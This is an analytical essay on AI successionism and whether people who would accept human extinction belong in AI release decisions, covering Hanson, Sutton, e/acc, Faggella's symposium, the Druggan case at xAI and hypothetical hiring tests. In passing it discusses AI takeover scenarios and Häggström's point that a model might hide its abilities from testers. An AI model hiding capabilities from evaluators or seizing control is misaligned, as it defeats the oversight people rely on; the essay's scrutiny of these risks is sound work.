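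In some cases total utilitarianism requires killing everyone while negative utilitarianism forbids it. Suppose humanity's future contains 100 units of happiness and 40 of suffering, while a machine population would have 1,000 of happiness and 500 of suffering. A ruler can either leave humanity alone or replace it. Replacement would raise happiness minus suffering from 60 to 500, so a total utilitarian must kill everyone. But it would also raise suffering from 40 to 500, so a negative utilitarian must not. Knutsson adds that killing to prevent something terrible, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, generally seems easier to excuse than killing to make room for happier people.

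Utilitarians usually answer that, in practice, mass killing would almost never be the best act. In a forum thread, *How do most utilitarians feel about "replacement" thought experiments?*, one participant said that convinced consequentialists would have wanted to commit in advance not to kill this way. Knutsson raised the case of a leader of a totalitarian state that dominates the Earth, who could kill and replace everyone except a circle of like-minded allies. As with negative utilitarianism, only a side constraint against killing would reliably stop such a leader.

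### The argument from intelligence

The other argument makes less use of happiness and more of history:

1. More intelligent systems tend to gain power over less intelligent ones.
2. AIs will become more intelligent than humans.
3. So AIs will probably end up running the world.
4. This would continue a long growth of intelligence in the universe, which is good, or at least not ours to obstruct.
5. So we should accept it, or help it along.

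The first three steps are predictions, and someone can believe them and be horrified by them. In *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, a policy writer at OpenAI, describes how competition could take control of the economy away from people. If human managers only slow a company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them, and if this happens everywhere, markets may come to serve machines more than people. Ball says he finds that most people in technology assume this institutional future, usually without saying so. He does not call it positive. The fourth step turns a forecast into successionism, and successionists defend it in very different ways.

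In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's offspring and expected them eventually to leave us behind. The economist Robin Hanson insists that AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, he says that a descendant, in the general theory of natural selection, is any similar thing that an earlier thing causes to exist. AIs qualify because they inherit much of human culture, he argues, and he calls DNA "a temporary choice". Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even very different ones, and Hanson thinks we should regard AIs the same way instead of as rivals.

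Even if Hanson's definition of a descendant is right, people don't necessarily owe AIs a parent's indulgence. His definition also makes a novel a descendant of its author, and the pebbles in an avalanche descendants of the person who set it off, though Hanson considers these much less valuable descendants. A reader replied that people care about particular human beings and about humanity, but rarely about descendants as such. Natural selection may explain why parents love their children, but it doesn't follow that they should love whatever else fits the definition.

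Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2025, also uses the comparison with children. In a Wall Street Journal essay by David A. Price, excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity, Sutton said, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA". He had been more explicit in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), saying that biological extinction was not the point and that the light of our consciousness "can go on without meat humans".

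These remarks go well beyond a forecast, but they fall short of wanting people dead. Sutton openly expressed acceptance, whereas Landymore's headline, *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, suggests a secret wish. Sutton also mentioned consciousness, and if that is what must survive, an unconscious AI would not be a successor. He would then have as much reason as anyone to find out whether the machines were conscious before letting them take over. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, told Jacobin that people like Sutton want to play dice with humanity's future and that this should be a crime. When asked what he would outlaw, Bengio named efforts to build certain kinds of AI, which is different from outlawing the opinion.

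*Effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, is a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, calls it a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems, according to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). Verdon has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" (flesh and blood), though someone who holds that view could still wish biological life well. But his argument confuses predicting an outcome with approving of it. If the universe will produce greater intelligence whatever we do, it doesn't need our help. If our help makes a difference, we need a reason to give it, and the universe's direction isn't one, since the universe may also tend towards things nobody wants.

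### The Worthy Successor symposium

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, calls an AI a *worthy successor* if it is so capable and wise that people would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. On his podcast, The Trajectory, he asks guests how to define and create one, as in the episode *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*. By his definition, an AI could take over without being worthy, and he would have reason to oppose that.

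In September 2025 Faggella held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. A Vox reporter attended after agreeing to name only the keynote speakers. Faggella told the audience that they could tie their moral aspirations "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that now carries it, and suggested that AI might carry it much further. The audience applauded loudly. Faggella also expects AIs to have blissful experiences that humans cannot imagine, which brings his view close to the argument from wellbeing.

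Over drinks, a biologist said that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then control its own evolution and ours, and that only a select group of people would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said he was okay "on the cosmic level" with no humans surviving, because AIs learn from human writing and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

Vox concludes that successionism is not a fringe view, and notes that people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended Faggella's event, along with staff of think tanks that influence American AI policy. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Brad Carson, a former congressman, also attended and told the room that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called Carson brave and said that most people there disagreed with him. That is better evidence of support for successionism, but only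 among people Faggella had invited. Vox also mentions that the investor Marc Andreessen listed e/acc thinkers among his "patron saints" and that Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. Either man might have meant only that he wants technology to move faster.

### Positions that are not successionism

*Transhumanists* want people to use technology to improve their own bodies and minds, for example by living much longer. Some would even copy their minds onto computers. If the same people live on, nobody has replaced them, though philosophers disagree about whether a copied mind is the same person. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in 2017 that humans could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or find a successful way to merge with it. The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*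 treats the merger as a plan for a new species that would leave most people behind. That may happen, but Altman offered the merger as an alternative to fading away. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, John Danaher proposes creating artificial beings, which he thinks could give our lives more meaning, partly because human-like lives would then continue after our own. One can accept this without wanting human children to stop being born.

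Others would give AIs power but keep humans alive and well. In *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander calls this *handoverism* and complains that critics confuse it with "true successionism", the view that AIs may kill people or override their interests. He imagines an army of AI soldiers. If they obey the president, he can stage a coup at any time, so it might be safer to build soldiers loyal to democracy itself. That already puts AIs in ultimate control, though the purpose is to protect human freedom.

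In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the philosophy blogger Matthew Adelstein, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people should eventually leave nearly all important decisions to AIs. He thinks AIs could be wiser, kinder and quicker than people, and less likely to overlook the suffering of digital minds, who may one day vastly outnumber humans. He would hand over these decisions only if there were strong evidence that the AIs were not scheming, they were willing to revise their values for good reasons, and they had already done well with smaller responsibilities such as running a company. He suggests humans could keep control of the solar system while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe.

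This plan does not involve extinction, but it may not be stable. Adelstein wants the AIs to follow the objective moral truth if there is one. If that truth is total utilitarianism, digital minds could make better use of the solar system's resources than humans, who would have to hope that the AIs kept to the agreement anyway. Adelstein also predicts that if people learned they ought to fill the universe with enormous numbers of barely happy beings, they would probably refuse. He considers this a reason not to leave humans in charge, though others will see it as a point in humanity's favour.

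Zvi Mowshowitz opposes handing control to AI, but he admits in *Being Against Handoverism* that every alternative he knows of is at least as bad, except not building superintelligent AI. So a person may favour a handover simply because they expect someone to build it anyway, and we can infer little from that about how much they value human survival.

Tom Davidson's article for Forethought compares two catastrophes, a takeover by AI and a takeover by a human or small group. He calls AI takeover a serious risk but leans towards thinking it would be less bad. He reasons that evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, while companies train AIs to be helpful and honest, and that a human willing to seize the world is likely to be self-obsessed and may be vengeful. On the other hand, an AI that seized power would be one whose training had at least partly failed. Davidson also mentions that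 some humans may not care about extinction in itself, apparently as a further point against a human ruler.

### Value to whom

Vox's reporter objects that value is "always value to someone", not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that humans are valuable to humans. This objection is strong against anyone who wants to maximise intelligence for the universe's sake, because the universe gains nothing from being full of intelligence, but weaker against the argument from wellbeing. Defenders of that argument can accept the reporter's view of value and reply that a happy AI would also be someone to whom things have value.

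The objector could then appeal to loyalty. Parents may save their own child before a stranger's without believing that their child is objectively more important, and humans might likewise put humanity first. Shulman and Bostrom take this seriously, since governments already do more for their own citizens than for poorer foreigners. But they point out that people once defended racial oppression in much the same terms, and that if loyalty depends on shared social life, people may owe more to an AI they have worked beside for years than to a distant human stranger. Shiller dismisses the attachment to our species as a bias, like favouring one's own sex or race.

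Comparing loyalty to humanity with racism does not show that humans must make way for AI. Racists denied other people freedom, property and often life, whereas someone who declines to create a rival population, or to starve so that it can grow, takes nothing from anyone. Loyalty is a much better reason for refusing to make way than for mistreating AIs that already exist and can suffer.

A third objection is that the successor may have no wellbeing at all. Shulman and Bostrom assume that a suitably designed AI could be conscious, and Shiller calls doubt about whether we could ever know this "a very reasonable stance". Also, if an AI took over by force, its makers would have failed to control it, and nobody would have chosen its character. Davidson worries about AIs whose drives, such as a dislike of clocks that show the work is late, come mainly from automated training tasks. If AIs with such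 drives ran the universe, it might contain almost nothing that anyone would recognise as good.

Yet someone who simply multiplies probabilities by payoffs could still favor replacing humans with AIs while doubting that the AIs are conscious. In the energy example, digital minds with a 1% chance of feeling anything have an expected total of 1,200 months of life worth living, against 1,000 for humans. The chance would have to fall below 1 in 120 for humans to have the higher total. The possibility that the AIs would suffer changes the result, because it could make their expected total negative. So does the option of waiting, because replacement is irreversible and the universe will still be there after a century of research on consciousness. A successionist who cares about wellbeing therefore has strong reasons to be patient and to oppose a takeover by whichever AI comes first.

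### Does a whole family of ideologies favour extinction?

In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued that seven movements share roots in eugenics and drive the race to build human-level AI. They group the movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism (an early and optimistic form of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation of runaway machine intelligence), cosmism (the hope of spreading minds through space), Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means an online community devoted to better reasoning. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and careers, and longtermists give great weight to the far future. Globaia, summarizing the paper, cautions that many AI researchers have never heard of these ideologies and that the claim is about the people who set the goals and pay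 for the work.

The charge about extinction comes mainly from Torres. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* says that a pro-extinctionist ideology is "fairly widespread within Silicon Valley" and that its adherents would think it good if intelligent machines took over and humanity died out. Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, argued in *Asterisk* that the TESCREAL theory treats movements with some shared history as a single ideology, although their members disagree about important things.

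Torres has a point about the shared premises, since many people in these movements think that what a mind is made of does not matter and that the future could contain vastly more minds than the present. Shulman and Bostrom observe that, on many views of this kind, failing to populate the future with super-beneficiaries would be an "existential catastrophe", the term longtermists use for the worst disasters. A future in which humans flourished for a million years but never built digital minds could then count as a terrible failure. Someone who believes this lacks one of the usual reasons for resisting the replacement of humans.

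But people can lose one reason to oppose extinction without favouring it, and those in this section draw very different conclusions from those premises. Shulman and Bostrom want humans to keep a share, Adelstein would reserve a solar system for them, and Alexander calls true successionism "a compact description of the thing that AI safety is against". Effective altruists have paid for much of the research meant to stop AI from killing everyone, while e/acc, which is not among the seven, wants AI development to go faster.

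Part of the disagreement is about what "extinction" means. Torres counts the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* as extinction even if everyone alive had chosen to become something else. That standard makes pro-extinctionism look widespread, because it covers both a transhumanist who hopes to spend the next thousand years in an improved body and a researcher who would not mind if AIs killed us all. Brennan's objection is strongest here, because only the researcher is willing to see anyone die.

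## What a rule of exclusion would say and whom it would catch

Brennan and Torres disagree about a label. If people could lose their jobs over that label, someone would have to define it exactly and decide what should happen to the people it fits. AI Frontiers calls the influence of utilitarianism at AI companies "a severe insider threat" and suggests that the US government block that influence once AI research depends less on individual humans. But it does not specify whether the government should have utilitarians fired, stop companies from hiring them, or only limit what they decide.

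### Six measures

The measures below run roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Measure | Who can impose it | What it costs the person |
|---|---|---|
| Public criticism | Anyone | Reputation, and perhaps later job offers |
| Disclosure | Employers and appointing officials, as a condition of the post; legislatures, by statute | Privacy, and whatever criticism follows |
| Recusal | The person, or the rules of the board or company | A say in one decision; salary and rank stay the same |
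| Refusal to appoint | Voters, employers, appointing officials, legislatures that confirm appointments | An opportunity, often without learning why |
| Dismissal | Employers, boards, appointing officials; voters, at the next election | Income, standing and sometimes unvested shares |
| Legal bar | Legislatures | Every post the law covers, whoever the employer is |

Public criticism and disclosure leave people in their posts, so neither is strictly exclusion, though either can lead to it. A candidate who discloses his view might find no one willing to hire him, even if no one is allowed to bar him for it.

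To be useful, a disclosure form would also have to ask what the candidate counts as survival. Peter Thiel eventually answered "yes" when Ross Douthat asked him about human survival, and that answer would clear him if the form asked only a yes-or-no question. But as Torres points out, Thiel went straight on to say that he wanted people to be able to transform their minds and their entire bodies, which is the part Torres objects to.

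Recusal works best when someone else can make the decision. The pathogen board can decide without one of its nine votes, but a chief executive who stepped aside from every decision about releasing a powerful AI would give up much of the job.

Refusing to appoint someone is easier than dismissing him, because an official seldom has to explain why she preferred another candidate. Refusals are also hard to check for abuse, since a candidate who never learns the reason cannot contest it. Dismissal is more visible and usually hurts more, because the person has already built a life around the job.

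A legal bar has a much wider scope than a decision by voters or an employer. A researcher dismissed by one AI company can apply to its competitors, whereas a statute could shut him out of the field. The legislature would also have to define the forbidden view, say what counts as proof that someone holds it, and respect whatever protection the law gives to belief. But a statute might be the only one of these measures that could remove a founder who controls his own company, since he has no employer and voters did not elect him.

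### Michael Druggan and xAI

The clearest case of someone losing a job in AI over a view of this kind is Michael Druggan, a Carnegie Mellon graduate who left xAI in 2025. According to TechIssuesToday, a small technology news site, he subscribed to the "worthy successor" idea, which Daniel Faggella also promotes. In an argument on X, another user told him, "I would prefer my child to live". Druggan replied, "Selfish tbh" (to be honest). He later deleted the reply, but a user kept a screenshot.

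Druggan gave his reasons in a longer post. He wrote that if a future AI had 10<sup>100</sup> times the moral significance of a human, "doing anything to prevent it from existing would be extremely selfish of me". He added that this would be true even if the AI threatened him or the people he cared about most.

This argument depends almost entirely on the enormous number. There are about 8.3 billion people, so even a chance of about 1 in 10<sup>90</sup> of creating one such AI would matter more than all of them put together. Someone who reasons this way could accept human extinction without disliking humans, or even thinking their extinction would probably do any good, as long as he assigns the AI a large enough value. Druggan offered no evidence that any mind could matter that much, and a person who doubts that moral significance can be multiplied in this way has no reason to accept the conclusion.

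He then announced that he no longer worked at xAI because of "things I posted on this account relating to my stance on AI philosophy". TechIssuesToday reports that he later denied being "anti-human" or wanting extinction. He said that non-humans can have moral significance, which depends on intelligence and emotion, not DNA. He maintained that creating superintelligence was "worth the risk", even if it threatened humanity.

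TechIssuesToday writes that xAI "terminated" Druggan, while AI Frontiers says only that he announced he was no longer employed there. Both rely on Druggan for the reason his employment ended. Neither describes his duties, so it is unclear whether he held a high-stakes role. PupuWeb reports that Musk responded to the news with "Philosophical disagreements". That would be the best evidence that the company objected to the view itself, but PupuWeb is a weak source, and the quote should be treated as unconfirmed.

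Even if Druggan's account is accurate, xAI may have cared more about the embarrassment than about the philosophy. Telling a parent that it is selfish to want a child to live is bad publicity for any company. TechIssuesToday also describes an earlier dispute at xAI over a post that had nothing to do with extinction. Benjamin De Kraker, an engineer, resigned that February after the company told him to delete a ranking of its unreleased Grok 3 model against competitors' models or lose his job.

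The episode also doesn't show that xAI generally removes the people who would make its AI more dangerous. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit by another engineer, Devin Kim, who claims that the company dismissed him in September 2025 for complaining that it neglected safety. If his claim is true, then within a few months xAI parted with a man who thought superintelligence was worth the risk and dismissed another for complaining about safety.

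Musk has since written something that resembles Druggan's view. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and is then no longer needed. Torres (2026), in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, reports that many people took Musk to mean that AI should replace humanity. That reading goes slightly beyond the post, since people could launch superintelligence into space and stay alive on Earth. But earlier the same year Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, had concluded that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent. If these readings are right, Druggan lost his job over a view that Musk, his employer, came to share, and Musk has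 far more influence over what happens.

### Five applicants

A written rule would at least apply to everyone in the same way. Suppose an AI company is filling a seat on the committee that decides whether to release its most powerful models, and five people apply:

- An environmentalist has no children and thinks the Earth would be better off if everyone made the same choice. She would never force anyone.
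- A philosophy lecturer is an antinatalist who agrees with Benatar about both birth and killing.
- A safety researcher is a total utilitarian. He spends his days trying to prevent AI from killing people, because he thinks extinction would waste an enormous future.
- An engineer believes that AI is humanity's rightful successor. Like Druggan, he does not want anyone to die but considers superintelligence worth the risk.
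- An executive loves humanity, has four children, and puts the chance that the company's next model will kill everyone at one in a million.

The company considers three rules. The *value test* excludes anyone who believes that human extinction would not be bad. The *trade-off test* excludes anyone who would accept extinction for a greater good. The *consent test* excludes anyone who would knowingly raise the risk of extinction without the public's consent. The table shows the likely results.

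| Applicant | Value test | Trade-off test | Consent test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmentalist | Excluded | Excluded, unless voluntary extinction is exempt | Admitted |
| Antinatalist lecturer | Probably excluded | Excluded, unless voluntary extinction is exempt | Admitted |
| Utilitarian safety researcher | Admitted, unless the question mentions successors | Excluded, if he answers as his theory implies | Depends on what he would do if the public chose less than the best future |
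| Believer in AI successors | Depends on whether AIs count as humanity's continuation | Excluded | Excluded, if he would act on his belief without permission |
| Executive | Admitted | Admitted, unless accepting a small risk counts | Depends on whether his own estimate of the risk decides the matter |

The value test does badly here because the two people it most reliably excludes, the environmentalist and the lecturer, are unlikely to kill anyone. Even they might pass, depending on what the company means by extinction. Neither would welcome a pandemic, so if the question is about people dying, both can truthfully answer that extinction would be terrible. The test applies to them only if it is about the state of the world afterwards.

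The lecturer may not have an opinion about that state. Eulogies for Everyone's *Two Ways of Wanting the Future to Be Empty* (2026) argues that the most defensible forms of antinatalism are claims about a class of acts, the creation of new beings who can feel. Someone could think these acts are wrong without thinking an empty world is good, just as someone can think it wrong to break a promise even if breaking it would make the world happier. Most antinatalists probably think a world without people would be no loss, but the company could not infer from the word "antinatalist" alone that the lecturer thinks so.

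Her antinatalism might even be useful to a company worried about AI successors. In *Do we have Procreative Obligations to AI Superbeneficiaries?*, Conklin (2023) asks whether we ought to create AIs whose interests exceed ours in quality or quantity, especially if human wellbeing may be at stake, and uses an antinatalist argument to conclude that we have an obligation *not* to create them. If she applied her doubts about birth to machines too, she might be the committee's firmest opponent of replacement, yet the value test would exclude her and might admit the engineer.

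If the question on the form is whether it would be bad for intelligent life on Earth to end, the engineer can sincerely answer yes and pass, because he thinks something valuable would continue after humans. AI Frontiers notes that the Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom led at Oxford until it closed, sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans specifically. A future in which happy AIs outlived us would be a disaster only in the second sense. The form would therefore have to mention humans, and perhaps *Homo sapiens*, but then a transhumanist who hopes to live for a thousand years in a new body might fail it too.

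### How much risk counts as acceptance

The trade-off test comes closer to excluding the people who worry critics of successionism. It excludes the engineer no matter what he calls his successors. It also excludes the safety researcher, whose theory implies that humans should make way if this would create enough wellbeing elsewhere. An exemption for voluntary extinction would spare the environmentalist and the lecturer.

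But the safety researcher may not intend to do what his theory recommends in an imaginary case. He might think that real plans to replace humanity would almost certainly go wrong, or that his theory needs a constraint against killing. AI Frontiers admits that some utilitarians would shy away from the most extreme conclusions and that perhaps none of the influential people it discusses would endorse extinction. Its evidence about those people includes a shared house and two marriages linking AI company staff to the founders of effective altruist organisations. These ties may help explain how ideas spread, but they would be a poor basis for deciding whether a particular researcher would sacrifice the species.

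AI Frontiers gives a better reason for concern. A utilitarian may never have to choose between human extinction and a happy universe, but he may well have to choose between a safer future for humans and a risky attempt at a much better one. He might take the risk while sincerely hoping that everyone survives. Druggan described the same position. For the trade-off test to catch it, "accept extinction" has to include accepting some chance of extinction, and the test has to specify how large a chance.

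A discussion on the newsletter of the Swedish statistician Olle Häggström shows how hard it would be to choose a threshold for acceptable risk. A reader wrote that he would "absolutely accept 1%" as the risk of human extinction, and would think seriously about 20%, if superintelligence otherwise gave everyone good lives lasting a thousand years. He wants to cure people who are now ill, and he thinks humanity may not survive the next thousand years without superintelligence anyway. These reasons have little to do with replacing humans. He values human life by any ordinary standard, yet a 1% chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths, about the population of Germany.

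If the company sets the limit at 1%, this reader is on the borderline and the executive passes easily. If it excludes people who would accept any risk at all, it may have nobody left to appoint, since supporters of nuclear deterrence also accept some chance of an unlimited war. If it excludes only people who would accept certain extinction, it will rule out a few philosophers who answer hypothetical questions honestly but allow someone who would take a 20% risk of extinction next year.

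### Knowledge and permission

The consent test excludes people who would raise the risk of extinction without permission, regardless of how much they value humanity. A person can think that the human race is a plague, or that a machine would be worth more than all of us, and still pass if he refuses to impose that judgment on everyone else. This is much closer to a rule about conduct than to a rule about belief, though it still requires predicting what someone would do. A company could avoid the prediction by excluding only people who have already raised the risk without permission, but the first such act might cause extinction.

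AI Frontiers describes a case in which the public votes to limit AIs' power and keep humans in charge. Some utilitarians think this gives up too much future wellbeing and secretly release AIs able to take control. Others make the same calculation but argue against the limits, lose the vote, and obey the result. The two groups could hold identical views about the value of human survival, so the value and trade-off tests would treat them alike, but only the first group fails the consent test.

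The executive is a harder case. He believes the chance of disaster is one in a million, which gives 8,300 expected deaths. If the real chance is 10%, the figure is 830 million. The test could exclude him for "knowingly" adding even a very small risk, but then it would also exclude anyone who launched a safer model. If the test instead relies on his own estimate and ignores tiny risks, he passes because he is complacent, and other applicants become more likely to fail the more carefully they study the danger.

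Lawyers distinguish recklessness, which usually means disregarding a known risk, from negligence, which means failing to take the care that a reasonable person would. The consent test could borrow the stricter standard, negligence, and apply to anyone who ought to have known that the risk was serious. Someone other than the executive would then have to assess the risk, and that assessment would matter more than how much the executive cares about humanity. This is a considerable improvement, because an executive who cares about people but misjudges the risk may do more harm than an environmentalist with a bleak philosophy.

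Consent also needs a definition. Häggström told his reader that ordinary people should at least "be asked for permission before we set the world on fire". The reader agreed that asking would be nice, but said that most decisions in history were made without a vote and warned Häggström not to take a referendum's result for granted. Both have a point. A company that needs everyone's agreement will never release anything, and a vote in one country would not give it the consent of people elsewhere who face the same risk. A national law passed after public debate would be more workable, but it would leave out most of the people whose lives are at stake.

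### Torres as a hard case

Émile Torres, who has done more than almost anyone to warn the public about pro-extinctionism in Silicon Valley, might fail the value test. Torres leans towards the equivalence view, on which a painless extinction that everyone had freely chosen would not be bad. An official who asked only whether being extinct would be bad could therefore put Torres in the same category as the engineers Torres criticises. This mistake is easy to make, as in the summary of Eulogies for Everyone's *The World* (2026), which says that the essay "follows the extinctionists" and lists Torres among them, next to efilism.

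Torres's statements suggest the opposite. In a comment on Häggström's newsletter, Torres calls a world run by digital posthumans "a direct threat to the continued survival and flourishing of *Homo sapiens*" and mentions a niece and nephew among those who would lose control of their lives. Torres advocates nothing "beyond debate and persuasion" for dealing with people who want such a world. That statement concerns AI utopianism in general, and it matches the mildest of the six measures. Torres would easily pass the consent test.

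But a rule that used Torres's own classifications could exclude a very wide range of people. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres separates the "replacement view", that posthumans should take humanity's place, from the "coexistence view", that we should create posthumans but keep humans too. Torres thinks coexistence is totally implausible, since posthumans running the world would have no use for us and would want the resources we consume. Torres treats Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as an example of pro-extinctionism because he has written about radically modifying human biology and about digital human minds, but concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out.

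Sam Altman is another of the essay's examples, but Torres does not always describe him the same way. Torres's Truthdig article *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions* includes the line that Altman "thinks human extinction is a best-case scenario". Its main evidence is his hope that people will merge with AI, including his remark that he would love to have his brain uploaded. In the comment to Häggström, however, Torres describes Altman as an advocate of "digital eschatology", a largely descriptive view that digital beings will dominate the future, and argues that this is more or less indistinguishable from pro-extinctionism in practice.

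Torres may be right about where a merger would lead, but that is a prediction Altman could reject. Excluding him for it would mean judging him by what a critic thinks his hopes imply. Torres applies the phrase "pro-extinctionists in practice" even to Toby Ord, a philosopher known for arguing that human extinction would destroy a vast and valuable future. The value test would allow Ord to take the seat but not Torres, whereas a company that adopted Torres's idea of pro-extinctionism in practice would have to exclude Ord and admit Torres.

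### How many people would fail

Nobody has a good count of the people in AI who would fail these tests. Andrew Critch, the researcher whom Forethought credits with the word "successionism", has estimated that about 5% of AI professionals would embrace extinction because AI will be fitter to survive. He thinks another 10% or so are comfortable with it because AI will be morally superior and the universe will be better if it replaces us. If the groups do not overlap, about 150 of a company's 1,000 AI professionals would fail the trade-off test. AI Frontiers repeats these estimates in support of its case, but they come from one man and should not carry much weight in deciding how many people to exclude.

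The evidence about the public is better. Schubert, Caviola and Faber surveyed about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, including British students, for *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). In a version of Parfit's comparison of peace and two wars, participants considered no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills 100%. They judged whether the step from none to 80% or the step from 80% to 100% made the greater difference. The researchers classed those who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

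Fewer than a quarter of the British participants who answered the plain version of the question judged human extinction uniquely bad. MatthewJBar, a writer on an online forum, quotes the paper's finding that participants asked in the most straightforward way "do not find human extinction uniquely bad", and uses it as evidence that most people do not give great weight to the far future. The finding does not mean that participants were indifferent to extinction, since most thought that humanity should prevent it. Someone can think the last 20% of deaths terrible and still think the first 80% worse.

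So the value test, read literally, would not exclude most of these people. A stricter test, requiring applicants to hold the further-loss view and to think the lost future worse than billions of deaths, would exclude roughly three in four applicants if they answered as the British group did. Some of the company's critics might want such a test, since an equivalence theorist has less reason to protect the future. But it would exclude ordinary people for giving a common answer, and it would favour longtermists, whom AI Frontiers and Torres both distrust.

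Other participants considered a catastrophe that made people unable to have children instead of killing them, and nearly half found extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to about three-quarters when participants were told that survival would lead to a far better future than the present. The wording of a test could therefore affect who passes almost as much as the applicants' convictions do, and most people have probably never had a settled opinion on the matter.

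Some members of the public go further. Instapundit's *PAUL EHRLICH WON THE DEBATE* (2026), a post on a conservative blog, quotes a former letters editor of the Washington Post who found it "consistently shocking" how many letters suggested that the human race should just go extinct. People who write to newspapers are not a representative sample, and some of them were surely venting about the news. Read strictly, though, the value test would require a company to reject an applicant if it found she had written such a letter, even if she wrote it twenty years earlier after an oil spill.

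## The arguments for exclusion

A company would need a very good reason to reject an applicant over a twenty-year-old letter. Supporters of exclusion can offer four: people who would accept human extinction are unfit for certain jobs, they will take bigger risks, they have no right to take those risks on everyone's behalf, and they are an insider threat. These arguments support different rules, and some depend much less on a person's beliefs than they seem to.

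### Fitness for the post

1. Some posts exist to protect people from a particular harm.
2. Someone who does not mind that harm is unfit for such a post, however skilled he is.
3. Some high-stakes roles exist partly to protect humanity from extinction.
4. People with extinction-tolerant views do not mind extinction, or do not mind it enough.
5. So they are unfit for those roles.

A city would be foolish to hire a building inspector who knows the safety code by heart but does not care whether buildings fall down. Nobody can follow him to every site, and he has no reason of his own to recheck a crack.

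*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason, although it is not about hiring. It defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. People who work through others keep control only if those others' goals are sufficiently aligned with their own. If the public wants to survive and the people who decide on AI releases do not care whether it does, the public has less control over its survival than it thinks.

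But people often do a job well without sharing its purpose. A lawyer can defend a client she believes is guilty, and a vegetarian who thinks nobody should eat meat can be an excellent meat inspector. Professional pride and the fear of dismissal may supply the missing motivation. Chin and colleagues also require only *sufficient* alignment.

A defender of exclusion can reply that these examples work because the standards are clear and other people check the work. The meat inspector has a list of diseases to look for. Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that nobody has an equivalent list for advanced AI. No finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet after release, and a clever enough model might hide its abilities from the testers. A release committee therefore has to judge how suspicious to be of an odd result, or whether to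 ask for another month. A member who did not care about the outcome could choose the easier course every time without breaking a rule.

This is a good reply, but it works only against people who are indifferent to the harm. Benatar and most equivalence theorists are more like an inspector who would not mind if a building stood empty forever, but would be horrified if it fell on the tenants. He is fit to inspect buildings, and would be a poor choice only for a job meant to keep them occupied. Similarly, an equivalence theorist might be a poor choice to run a shelter whose survivors were meant to repopulate the Earth. The argument is much stronger against efilists, and against successionists who would let AIs kill people.

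A cruder version of the argument is that people without children have no stake in the future and so should not make decisions about it. It fails because childless people care about nieces, friends, pupils and unfinished work, and because parents who misjudge a risk endanger their own children as well as other people's.

### How much risk a leader will accept

1. People in high-stakes roles have to decide on projects that offer a benefit but carry some chance *p* of human extinction.
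2. A leader who weighs the two will go ahead when *p* is below *B*/*L*, where *B* is the expected benefit and *L* is the loss he assigns to extinction.
3. A leader with an extinction-tolerant view assigns a smaller *L* than other people do.
4. So he will go ahead at higher levels of risk.
5. Since everyone bears the risk, he should not be the one to decide.

The project looks worthwhile if the benefit, *B*, is greater than the expected loss, *p* × *L*. Dividing both sides by *L* shows that the risk, *p*, must be below *B*/*L*. If the benefit is worth 1 unit, a leader will accept only risks below 1/*L*.

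| Loss assigned to extinction (*L*) | Highest acceptable chance of extinction |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 0, or less than 0 | No limit |

Only someone in the bottom row is neutral about extinction or welcomes it. A leader with an *L* of 10 thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as the project would be good. He could honestly tell an interviewer that he wants humanity to survive, and he would never press a button to end it. Yet he would accept a 10% chance of killing everyone, a hundred times the risk that a leader with an *L* of 1,000 would accept.

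A leader with a low *L* will also give up less of a project's benefit for safety. Suppose the risk is 0.08%, which is low enough for both leaders to accept, and a further round of tests would halve it. The reduction of 0.04 percentage points is worth 0.4 units to the leader with an *L* of 1,000, but only 0.004 units to the one with an *L* of 10. If the tests would reduce the project's benefit by a tenth, or 0.1 units, only the leader with the higher *L* would run them.

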